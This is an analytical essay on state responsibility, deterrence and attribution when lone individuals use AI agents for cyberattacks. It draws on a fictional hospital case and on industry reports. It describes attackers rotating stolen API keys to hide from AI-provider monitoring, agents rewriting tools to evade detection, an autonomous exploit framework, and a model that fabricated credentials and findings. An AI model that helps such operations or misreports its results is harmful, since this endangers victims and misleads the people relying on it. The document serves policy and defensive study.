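# Deterrence and state responsibility when individuals can mount state-level cyberattacks

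## The law and the deterrence theory a government starts from

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state must answer for a wrongful act and what it then owes the injured state. Cyber deterrence is the effort to prevent attacks on computer systems by convincing would-be attackers that they would lose more than they gained. International lawyers and military strategists developed the two subjects largely separately, but both assumed much the same attacker, a government or a group working for one, since few others could assemble the skilled people a serious cyber operation needed. AI models have weakened that assumption. One person, possibly with no government behind them, can now run campaigns that required a skilled team a year or two ago.

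After a cyberattack disables its hospitals, a government has to work out how to prevent the next attack and what the law lets it do about this one. The two questions are connected because a threat deters only people who believe the government will carry it out, and a government that means to respect international law can carry out only lawful threats. Lawful remedies mostly serve to end a wrong and repair it, which may do little to discourage a stranger in another country. The Stimson Center's policy paper *Beyond Denial* argues that holding attackers to account under agreed norms and international law would itself help to deter them. That is plausible for states, which have reputations and trade to lose, but less obvious for an individual such as a student with a laptop.

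### A fictional case

Suppose a student working alone in one country, the origin state, uses an AI model sold by a company in another, the provider state. The student gets access with an API key stolen from one of the company's customers. (An API key is a secret code that gives its holder paid access to a model over the internet.) The student uses the model to run AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. The agents run on servers rented in a third country, the compute state. Within three hours they break into the hospital network of the victim state, and its hospitals cancel operations for four days.

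The student once worked as an intern at a firm that does work for the origin state's military.

On the first morning, the victim state's government knows only that its hospitals have stopped operating. Its legal adviser will have to find out the rest, or get others to, and then tell ministers which of the three foreign states, if any, has done something for which it must answer. None of them has visibly done anything, and their links to the attack are a resident of one, a company in another and a data centre in the third.

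### Punishment and denial

The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), described deterrence as discouraging people from an act by making them expect it to do them more harm than good. Strategists have traditionally distinguished two ways of doing this. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as sanctions, criminal charges, a cyberattack in return or, at the extreme, military force. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, or makes success worth too little to bother with. During the Cold War nobody could build a good defence against nuclear missiles, so denial received little attention and many people came to use "deterrence" to mean only punishment. Strategists took up denial again when they began to think about attacks on computers.

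Punishment needs an identified target that has something to lose within the punisher's reach. Both conditions held in the nuclear case. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the isotopes in their material help investigators tell one state's from another's. In cyberspace, Nye wrote, the attacker's identity is uncertain, many adversaries are unknown, and it is unclear what a government can threaten to damage and for how long. A government that guesses can punish the wrong party. After thieves took 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified the culprits as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

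Even after finding the attacker, a government needs something it can threaten. A state has embassies, exports, foreign reserves and officials who travel, but the student has almost none of these.

Denial avoids the difficulty because it is, in Nye's phrase, "indifferent to attribution". A hospital that fixes a software flaw closes it to students and military units alike, and one that can restore its systems from a clean backup in an hour loses an hour of surgery instead of four days. But Nye did not think denial was sufficient. He expected good defences to stop most attacks by unsophisticated users, so that governments could concentrate on the military and intelligence agencies of major powers, some of whose intrusions would get through anyway. This approach depends on skill being scarce. The student fits neither group, because he or she has an amateur's background but, for three hours, something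 close to a professional's capabilities.

Strategists have not agreed since. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, sort the debate into five loose schools, from people who borrow from nuclear strategy to sceptics who doubt that governments can deter malicious activity in cyberspace at all. The sceptics point out that punishment depends on clear thresholds, quick attribution and credible retaliation, and that defenders often have none of these. Another school puts resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover, ahead of deterrence. Hurel and Mott object that resilience alone leaves nearly the whole burden on the defender and may embolden attackers who expect no consequences. They prefer diplomatic, economic and military pressure that governments build up over time and fit to the particular adversary, though they admit it is hard to show that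 any such measure made an attacker hold back. The adversary in their central question is also a state. They ask how Britain and its allies could deter another breach after a state operation had caused an incident of the most serious category.

### When a state must answer

The law starts from the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), or Articles on State Responsibility. They were adopted by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law. That December, the General Assembly took note of the Articles, commended them to governments and left open what further action to take. The Articles are not a treaty, but most of them count as customary international law, which binds states because states follow it in practice and accept it as law. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations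 to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, treats the Articles' rules on attribution as settled custom. Its evidence includes a UN survey that found 163 cases between 2001 and January 2016 in which courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles.

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when its conduct, which may be an action or an omission,

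- is attributable to the state under international law, and
- breaches an international obligation of that state.

A state is responsible only if both elements are present. If an army officer on duty sends a rude email to a foreign hospital, the conduct is the state's, but it probably breaches no obligation. If a private citizen wrecks the hospital's network, the harm is enormous, but it may still be true that no state has acted. The citizen may well be a criminal under the domestic law of several countries. Harm is not one of the elements. Four days without surgery show how serious the attack was, but not whether any state carried it out or broke a rule.

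A state can be responsible for an omission, meaning something it failed to do, so in the hospital case a state that never sent the student could still have neglected a duty of its own. That duty would be what lawyers call due diligence, but states disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace.

The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* explains that the Articles contain only secondary rules, which set out the general conditions under which a state is responsible and the consequences. To show a breach, an adviser therefore has to find a primary rule outside the Articles that imposes the duty, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force or the customary rule against intervention in another state's affairs.

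Once both elements are present, the responsible state must stop the act if it is still going on and, where circumstances require, give assurances that it will not repeat it. It must also make full reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying for the damage or, where these do not repair the injury, acknowledging the breach or apologising. Under Article 39, negligence by the injured state, or by the body on whose behalf it claims, is taken into account when setting reparation. A hospital that ignored known flaws in its software could therefore make an attack more damaging and also reduce the reparation owed to its country.

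If the responsible state does not comply, the injured state may, under strict conditions, take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending its performance of a treaty with that state. Their only permitted purpose is to get the responsible state to meet its obligations. This fits poorly with deterrence by punishment, because a government may use a countermeasure to press a wrongdoer to stop and make reparation, but not to hurt it as a lesson to others. The government must also first establish which state, if any, is responsible, because countermeasures are available only against a responsible state.

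### Technical, political and legal attribution

"Attribution" is an overworked word, and officials who use it in the same meeting may mean different things by it.

Technical attribution means using evidence to identify the machines, people or groups that carried out an operation. In the hospital case, investigators would have to trace the intrusion to the rented servers and then to an account with the AI company. The account's key belonged to an innocent customer, so they would have to look past that customer to find the student. Attackers have long hidden behind chains of servers in several countries, and Nye warned that locating a machine is different from knowing who instigated the attack. AI may make attribution harder. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI-run attacks will leave investigators fewer of the clues they depend on, such as reused malware and the habits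 of human operators.

Political attribution is a government's public statement that a particular state or group is to blame for a cyber operation. Governments choose how much to reveal. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that some statements named individuals working for a particular state, while others named only a hacking group, and that statements had tended to become more specific. Disclosing evidence can expose intelligence sources. When the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it at first tried to avoid fully disclosing how it knew, and many technical experts did not believe it. A press leak about American access to North Korean networks reduced the doubts but exposed a sensitive source.

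Legal attribution means treating a person's conduct as the act of a state under international law. It is straightforward for soldiers and intelligence officers acting in their official capacity, but for private people it usually depends on whether the state instructed, directed or controlled them. Only legal attribution satisfies the first element of Article 2, so Chen and colleagues conclude that a political attribution cannot by itself justify countermeasures.

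The student's internship is the sort of fact that leads people to confuse these. Investigators might confirm it within days, and a minister could give a truthful speech about a hacker with links to a foreign military. The adviser still would not know whether the origin state is responsible. In a paper on non-escalatory attribution, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) advised states to develop the technical capacity to investigate incidents, so that their reactions do not make a conflict worse.

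### Expert manuals and UN norms

Lawyers often turn to the *Tallinn Manual* for the details of how the general law applies to computers. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia, brought together the legal experts who wrote it, and the current edition dates from 2017. The Manual has no legal force. It represents only the experts' own views, which neither NATO nor any state has to accept. In 2021 the CCDCOE started a five-year project to revise it, partly on the basis of what governments themselves had begun to say.

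Those government statements, known as national positions, carry more weight than professors' views because states make international law. The CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, which draws on meetings with 46 states, reports general agreement that international law applies to cyber activity but diverging views on how particular rules apply.

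States have debated information security at the UN since 1998, when Russia introduced the first resolution on it. Much of the negotiation took place in Groups of Governmental Experts, panels of officials from a limited number of states. The 2015 group's report set out eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour. Under these norms, states should weigh all the relevant information when they respond to an incident, including the difficulty of attribution, and should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. A later group's 2021 report added guidance on each norm. A state that ignores a voluntary norm fails to meet expectations but does not, for that reason alone, break the law.

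Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* (ICT is information and communications technology) shows how much the consensus reports left open. Some states accept only that certain principles of international law apply in cyberspace. States also disagree about whether a cyberattack can amount to an armed attack, which would give the victim a right of self-defence, and about whether they need a new treaty.

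All of these disputes have now passed to the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum that held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the forum decides by consensus, which in effect gives every state a veto, and is more likely to work on applying the existing norms than to write new ones. The agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* shows that international law took up part of one of the session's five days. The forum's two specialist groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. The victim state could describe the hospital attack to the forum and ask for support, but it could not get a ruling.

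### The adviser's questions

The adviser therefore has to work most of it out at home, roughly in this order:

1. Could one person with an AI model have done this, or does the skill involved still point to a state?
2. Who did it, and how sure is the government?
3. Does the student's attack count as an act of the origin state?
4. If it does not, did the origin state neglect a duty of its own to prevent or stop it?
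5. Does the provider state owe the victim state anything because the AI company operates from its territory?
6. Does the compute state owe it anything because the servers stood there?
7. Would the answers change if no student had been involved, and an AI company's own system had broken into the hospitals?
8. If a state is responsible, which countermeasures may the victim state take, and against whom?
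9. If no state is responsible, what may it still do to protect itself?
10. What would deter the next student, and a state inclined to shelter one?

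## What one person with an AI model can now do

The adviser's first question is whether one person with an AI model could have broken into the hospital network in three hours, or whether that still takes a government. Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies, because they can see what customers ask their models to do, while a victim's investigators usually see only what the attacker left behind. But each company sees only its own product, decides which cases to publish, and has a commercial interest in looking vigilant and in making its models look powerful.

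### A state campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage operation running through its coding tool, which it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

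The division of labour was new. The company estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a system to attacking it. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, the model worked about 25 minutes for each minute of human work.

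The group built few weapons of its own, relying overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools that anyone can download. It put its engineering effort into connecting them to Claude. Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less wealthy groups could potentially mount similar attacks. It also found that Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so people had to check its results. By the end of 2025, a government's hackers had shown that a small staff could supervise a large campaign, but it was still only a prediction that someone without government backing could do the same.

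### Criminals and spies in 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic published cases that bear on that prediction. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and warns that they are not typical, so they can show what some attackers managed but not how many could do the same.

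One group of cases, GTG-50014, involves criminals who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to leak it unless they pay. In one intrusion, the attackers started with a single stolen developer token, a credential that lets its holder act as a programmer on a company's systems, and had full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment roughly three hours later. In another, they broke into a company that supplies software over the internet and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In other attacks, they stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

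These people were not beginners, but they did not behave like an intelligence service. One French-speaking operator searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords that programmers had left in the code, while exposing the address of their own server. Anthropic noted that such operators often did not understand the systems they were breaking into and left the details to the AI.

The second case, GTG-20006, is a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic considers it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They copied mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.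 They also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. When a security product detected one of their tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until it was no longer detected. Detecting a tool used to give defenders some time, because the attacker had to build another.

The two campaigns are hard to rank by skill. The criminals were ahead in autonomy, since Anthropic places some of their work at the autonomous end of its scale, with agents attacking several victims at once for hours or days, while in the Russian operation a person still made each targeting decision. Anthropic concludes that state-sponsored hackers now differ from others mainly in intent rather than sophistication.

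The two cases don't quite support that. Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much faster, wider or deeper an attack went because of AI, but nobody can rerun the same intrusion without the AI and compare. Anthropic's statement that these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an informed judgement. The ShinyHunters affiliates are also several people who share methods and aims, rather than one person.

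Other attacks came closer to being the work of one person. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that one operator had used AI to help break into Mexican government bodies, and Anthropic's September cases include a lone hacktivist who used stolen API keys to attack European political organisations. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google follows, planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, using a chatbot, one prompt and a set of instructions for agents.

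### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. They didn't multiply these parts because a zero in any one would have made the whole score zero, even for someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack would succeed.

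The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify the activity, so the sample is not random.

Their finding about skill is the most relevant to the student. They took technical sophistication out of the score and checked how well it predicted the rest. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. The number of different techniques an attacker used was no better a predictor (0.27). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. The group stood out because it had built a system in which the AI linked the techniques together and carried them out as one operation.

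In the same data, about 69% of the 832 attackers used the model to develop tools such as malware, which is preparation for an attack. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 scored almost ten points above the average. So in the year to March 2026, the kind of help the fictional student received was available but rare, even among people Anthropic had caught.

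### Counting zero-days

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it or has fixed it. Finding one has generally taken rare expertise, and buying one a lot of money, so a rise in their use would be one sign that they had become easier to get.

Google counts the zero-days that it learns attackers have used. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023, and thought the numbers were settling down. The numbers have since risen. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found an average of 11 a month in 2026, up to August, against 8 a month in 2025 (summarised in Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). If that rate lasted all year, the total would be about 130, well above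 the 2023 record.

The larger increase was in the exploitation of flaws that were already public. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6, and zero-days account for only about three of the extra seven. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to study patches and published descriptions of flaws, because turning those into working attacks is easier than finding new flaws. In one case, an AI research agent working for defenders found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven.

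The time a hospital has to install a fix is shrinking to days, which may matter more to it than the number of zero-days. Still, Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, even as monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, to 10,740.

None of these totals separates states from individuals, or attacks that used AI from those that did not. Google can connect a few cases to AI directly. Its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thought that finding it early might have prevented this. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, telling reporters that for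 each such case "there are probably many more out there". He may be right, but the remark is an estimate, and his employer sells security services.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can cite Anthropic's own findings. The company wrote that none of the operations in its September collection depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, all of which defenders know well. Anthropic also said that an AI's autonomy and the harm an attack causes are separate matters, because a human had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. In its account, AI reduces the resources an attack requires but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged.

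The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer gave a more general reason for doubt in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), an article in the journal *International Security*. He argued that hackers who want to disrupt something must trade off speed, intensity and control, so a faster operation tends to do less damage or to escape its makers' control. He drew his evidence from Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, which mostly achieved little of strategic value. If he is right, automation that makes attacks faster would not necessarily make them more effective. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, have similarly distinguished headlines about autonomous attacks from what investigators have observed attackers doing.

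The findings of autumn 2026 weaken some of these objections more than others.

Actual use of AI in cyberattacks has moved closer to what headlines describe. In Anthropic's sample of 832 accounts, few attackers used AI inside a victim's network. Most operations in Anthropic's September collection used AI to carry out or coordinate the attack. The two samples are not comparable, since one includes many ordinary offenders and the other only notable cases. Markovic (2026) reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that in November Google found a framework that wrote and launched attacks on patched flaws with no human involved. Autonomous attacks may still be a small share of the total, but investigators are now observing them.

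Fabricated results have probably become a smaller obstacle as well. In 2025 a person had to check what Claude claimed to have found. In 2026 Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, whose system retested each finding for working access before adding it to a report. A model can still invent findings, but this check catches many of them without taking up the attacker's time.

The sceptics' point about novelty still stands, although a familiar technique can exploit an unfamiliar flaw. The lone hacktivist Anthropic described, for example, used a website flaw that nobody had documented. More importantly, an attacker can close a hospital with known methods. The sceptics therefore have a good answer to the claim that AI has given individuals a new class of weapon, but a weaker answer to the claim that one person can now do familiar things that used to take a team.

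Neither side has the evidence it would need to show whether AI makes attackers more effective. A proper test would compare how often similar attackers achieve their goals with and without AI. The companies publish cases that they noticed and stopped, which are of little use for estimating either rate.

### Speed, scale, access and strategic effect

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "state-level capability" as one thing. State hacking operations have traditionally had skilled people, time for them to work, the capacity to pursue many targets at once, and a government that could use the results. AI has not given individuals all of these advantages equally.

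Individuals can clearly now attack quickly. The break-in in the fictional case takes three hours, and ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a company's cloud systems at least as fast.

One person with an AI model can now also attack many targets quickly, though not necessarily successfully. GTG-50020, a single criminal, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a method that had worked once. The criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released and tried more than a dozen ways of getting it, all of which failed.

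Access to capable tools is spreading quickly, partly because attackers do not have to pay for it. Anyone can download frameworks that organise AI agents for an attack, and attackers with a stolen API key can use a model at someone else's expense. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one key they had stolen for about three weeks. The strongest models are an exception for now. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, its most powerful models, and credits their safeguards. Guru and colleagues reported that an early version of Mythos could find and exploit flaws at a level approaching that of the most skilled human researchers. The 2026 cases therefore show what attackers did with weaker models. If people like the student get a model comparable to Mythos without its safeguards, they will be able to do more than these cases show.

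A strategic effect, meaning a lasting change in what a government can do or chooses to do, depends on much besides getting into a network. The Russian operators' copy of the drone software is valuable to a state that is fighting a war and has the engineers and factories to use it. A criminal with the same files could sell them or demand a ransom. A state can also wait for months, combine stolen information with intelligence from its spies and satellites, and time a disruption to coincide with a military move, and a language model gives a student none of these advantages.

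But a person does not need strategic effect to do serious harm. Before AI agents existed, criminal gangs were already shutting down hospitals with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until it pays. The September cases mostly involve theft, spying and extortion. The closest they come to physical disruption is the ShinyHunters affiliates' claim, which Anthropic reports only as a claim, that they could control electric car charging in the homes of an energy company's customers. None of the cases shows one person using AI to close a country's hospitals for four days, but they do show individuals and small groups gaining enough control over a network to switch much of it off. It would be unwise to rely on all of them choosing not to do so.

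The answer to the adviser's first question is yes, one person could have done this. The speed of the break-in and the skill it required are therefore not good evidence that a government was behind it. They are not evidence against government involvement either, because the Russian operators and the criminals worked in much the same way.

### A change of degree or of kind

Lawyers disagree about how much this should matter to them. Those at a workshop at West Point, the US Army's military academy, split over whether AI brings a change of degree or of kind, according to the workshop's report, published in January 2026.

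If AI only lets more people launch more attacks at higher speed, governments will need more investigators and better defences, but their lawyers can go on applying the existing rules. If AI makes cyberattacks a different kind of problem, more and more victims will have nobody to hold to account, because those rules work mainly by holding states responsible. Governments would then have reason to reinterpret the rules or write new ones.

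The evidence since January shows familiar techniques, which suggests a change of degree rather than kind. The change in who can use them is much larger, and another year like the last would make it difficult to describe as more of the same. The law supports treating the change as one of degree, since nothing in Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility depends on the attacker's skill. The student is a private person, as he or she would have been in 2001, when the Articles were adopted, but a private person working alone then could seldom have created this much work for a government's legal adviser.

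## Finding out who did it when skill no longer points to a state

One person could have broken into the hospital network, so the adviser's second question, who did it, has more possible answers than it would have had a few years ago. On the first morning, investigators have the hospitals' logs and the address of a rented server in another country. They have to use these to identify the attacker, then find out whether anyone directed or supported that person.

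### The evidence investigators combine

Investigators rarely find one clue that identifies the attacker, so they collect several kinds of weak evidence and ask which suspect would best explain all of it.

Investigators usually begin with the servers, domain names and accounts an attack ran on. Attackers reuse this infrastructure, which lets investigators connect one operation to another. Anthropic tied about 70 fake news sites posing as independent local newsrooms to one French advertising agency because they all ran on the same shared hosting. An attack from a government's own network is a stronger clue, but CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a worked legal exercise about two fictional states, treats even that as insufficient by itself.

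Code can also connect attacks, because two break-ins that use the same unusual malware probably have the same author. AI is making this clue less useful. Unconnected attackers now download the same public frameworks for running AI agents, and the Russian spies in Anthropic's September collection had agents that kept rewriting their tools. Model-written code does have marks of its own. Google's analysts found a made-up severity score and textbook-style explanatory comments in the first zero-day exploit they believed an attacker had developed with AI, The Next Web reported. Those marks were good evidence that the attacker had used a model, but so many people use models that the marks do little to identify the attacker.

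Investigators could once roughly estimate an attacker's time zone from their working hours, because people sleep and take holidays, but AI agents don't. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers that Anthropic labelled GTG-10007 had agents that kept looking for software flaws while the hackers were away. The hours when a person types instructions still hint at their time zone, but the victim sees only what the agents do afterwards.

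An attacker's language reveals less about who they are than it seems to. The Russian speakers in Anthropic's collection include the spies, a criminal who robbed hotel-booking platforms, and a gang that sold fake access to Claude and had some Ukrainian-speaking members. An attacker can also plant a false clue by asking a model, in one sentence, to write its comments in another language.

Targets and motive are often more useful clues to an attacker's identity. The theft of the drone software pointed to a state at war. Yet private volunteers may attack the same targets as their government. IntelFusions' *Exposed server spills hacker's 14 months of attacks* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator whose unprotected server in Latvia held more than 14 months of recorded commands. The operator focused particularly on Ukrainian defence and aviation organisations, but also had lists that included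 about 600 vulnerable firewalls in Turkey, some of them in hospitals. Group-IB, the security company that found the server, could not establish the operator's nationality or a link to any state.

Governments also have secret sources, such as intercepted calls, informants and access to an attacker's own network. These can reveal who gave an order, and AI has probably changed their value least.

### The old inference from skill

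Skill used to be strong evidence of state involvement too, because few organisations except governments paid for the teams that serious attacks required. In a 2023 version of *Scenario 05*, the victims suspect amateurs after a crude first attack, but the scale of a second makes them think that a state may have taken part. Inferring a state's involvement from skill also helped with the harder part of attribution. The legal scholar Banks wrote in 2019 that tracing the machines behind an intrusion had become easier, but identifying the state or other party responsible was still hard.

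Inferring a state's involvement from an attacker's skill was never entirely safe. The criminals who robbed JPMorgan Chase were skilled enough that many people blamed Russia. States also do not always use advanced methods. In October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries issued an advisory about attacks on organisations worldwide, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). It lists eight software flaws, the oldest catalogued in 2014.

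AI has weakened the inference much more. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that for investigators, sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. According to ITPro, Google's analysts saw something similar in the six-hour theft of login details, where the attackers worked at a scale and speed that people usually associate with larger groups.

Anthropic's statement is about the level of skill, though, and its own analysts still rely on style. They linked the Russian operators to the state partly through the operators' tradecraft, or way of working. A habit unique to one group can still identify that group, even when many others have the same skill.

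### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. An investigator starts with the odds of one explanation against another, then multiplies them by how many times more likely a new clue is under the first explanation than under the second. The figures below are invented.

Suppose that states carry out 100 of every 1,000 serious attacks, and that 60% of state attacks use advanced tooling, compared with 2% of the rest. Advanced tooling is then 30 times as common in state attacks as in others. Of every 1,000 attacks, 60 state attacks and 18 others would use it, so finding it should raise an investigator's estimate of the probability that a state was responsible from 10% to about 77%.

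If AI gives advanced tooling to 30% of non-state attackers and states use it as often as before, a state is only twice as likely as a non-state attacker to use it. The odds that an attack with such tooling came from a state are then 2 to 9, a probability of 18%.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 attacks | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| State attacks with advanced tooling | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
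| Other attacks with advanced tooling | 18 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Chance that an attack with advanced tooling came from a state | 77% | 18% |

An investigator who blamed a state every time would once have been right about three times in four, but would now be right less than one time in five, even though states are behaving no differently. If AI also brought in more attackers and non-state attacks doubled to 1,800, the probability that a state was responsible would fall to 10%.

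Other evidence can make up for the loss. To raise the odds from 2 to 9 back to 30 to 9, investigators need clues that are together 15 times as likely if a state is behind the attack. Suppose the attackers used a server from an earlier operation that several governments had traced to an intelligence service, and took files of interest mainly to that state's armed forces. If the first clue is five times as likely when a state is responsible, and the second three times as likely, the two together are enough. A reliable intercept of an officer ordering the attack might be 100 times as likely, and would raise the probability to 96% on its own.

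The multiplication works only if the clues are independent. Russian comments in the code and working hours that fit Moscow may both appear because the operator lives there, and an analyst who counts them separately will be too confident. An attacker who wants to frame a state may also plant several clues at once.

### A lone hacktivist and an unnamed operator

Two cases from 2026 show how this works with real evidence.

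In the spring, a single French-speaking activist whom Anthropic labelled GTG-50029 used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The activist wrote a tool that searched public software packages for exposed API keys and checked which ones worked. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the tool rotated among them so that the activist's requests to Claude blended in with those of the keys' owners.

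Of 42 organisations the activist tracked, at least 14 lost control of some internal system. Agents took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one political campaigning platform. The activist hid a small program among the font files on another victim's server for sending remote commands, and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the infection back in. The activist also combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from other breaches and published a service on the dark web where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted political movement by name.

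An investigator working for just one of those 14 organisations would have seen an undocumented flaw, sabotaged backups and the theft of political data. They could reasonably, but wrongly, have suspected a foreign government of preparing to interfere in an election. Publishing the names made an activist a more plausible culprit, although states have leaked stolen political files too. The AI company's records would also have been misleading at first, because they tied the activity to the keys' owners. Anthropic lists this "cover" as one of three things that thieves gain from stolen AI credentials, along with free computing and something to sell.

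The other case is a framework that Google's researchers call exploit_agent, which wrote and launched attacks without a human. Google made it public on 16 November in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the framework compares widely used software before and after each security patch, works out which flaw the patch repairs, drafts an attack and carries it out. Data on the attackers' server indicated that they had targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education.

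Google could describe this machinery in detail, but not the people who ran it. It attributed the attack to Russian-speakers because of comments in the code, including one telling the user to enter API keys in a configuration file instead of pasting them into a chat. It named no group or state. This was sensible, because such comments show the language of whoever wrote the tool, or had a model write it, and someone else may have run it. Some of the scripts deleted rival attackers' remote-access programs, which would suit criminals competing for the same machines, but a government's hackers might also want a network to themselves. Many readers of a headline about Russian-speaking hackers will still think of the Russian government.

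### The records AI leaves behind

AI also creates evidence that investigators never used to have.

When an attacker uses a commercial model, the company running it can keep timestamped logs of the prompts, the model's answers and the commands the agents issued. It also has account records, such as sign-up details, payments and the IP addresses the customer connected from. Investigators have seldom had anything so close to a written record of what an attacker was trying to do.

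Anthropic placed GTG-10007, the group whose agents worked while their operators were away, in the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two of the operators as undergraduates studying computing at a university in the province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. It is still unclear who, if anyone, sent them. Their agents collected foreign military material that matched the priorities of state intelligence, which suggests a government customer. But the operators kept their own hands-on break-ins to victims inside China, which is odd for people working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not name an agency behind it.

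Attackers' own machines can hold similar records. Agents need notes to continue a campaign from one session to the next, and GTG-10007's agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions. Attackers who value speed over stealth also tend to leave obvious traces on their victims' networks, as Google observed with the new tools. Some leave their own servers exposed. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* reports that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, examined all 6,360 files on one such server, including logs of scans against more than 650,000 systems. More than 200 of the files showed strong signs that a model had helped write them.

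Investigators can use AI themselves to get through material on this scale. Chen and colleagues point out that using AI does not change what a government has to prove, and that the government may have to show how the software reached its result.

Provider records belong to private companies, usually in another country, and a victim state cannot order a foreign company to hand them over. It has to rely on the company's goodwill or ask the provider state to use its own legal powers, which may take longer than ministers are willing to wait.

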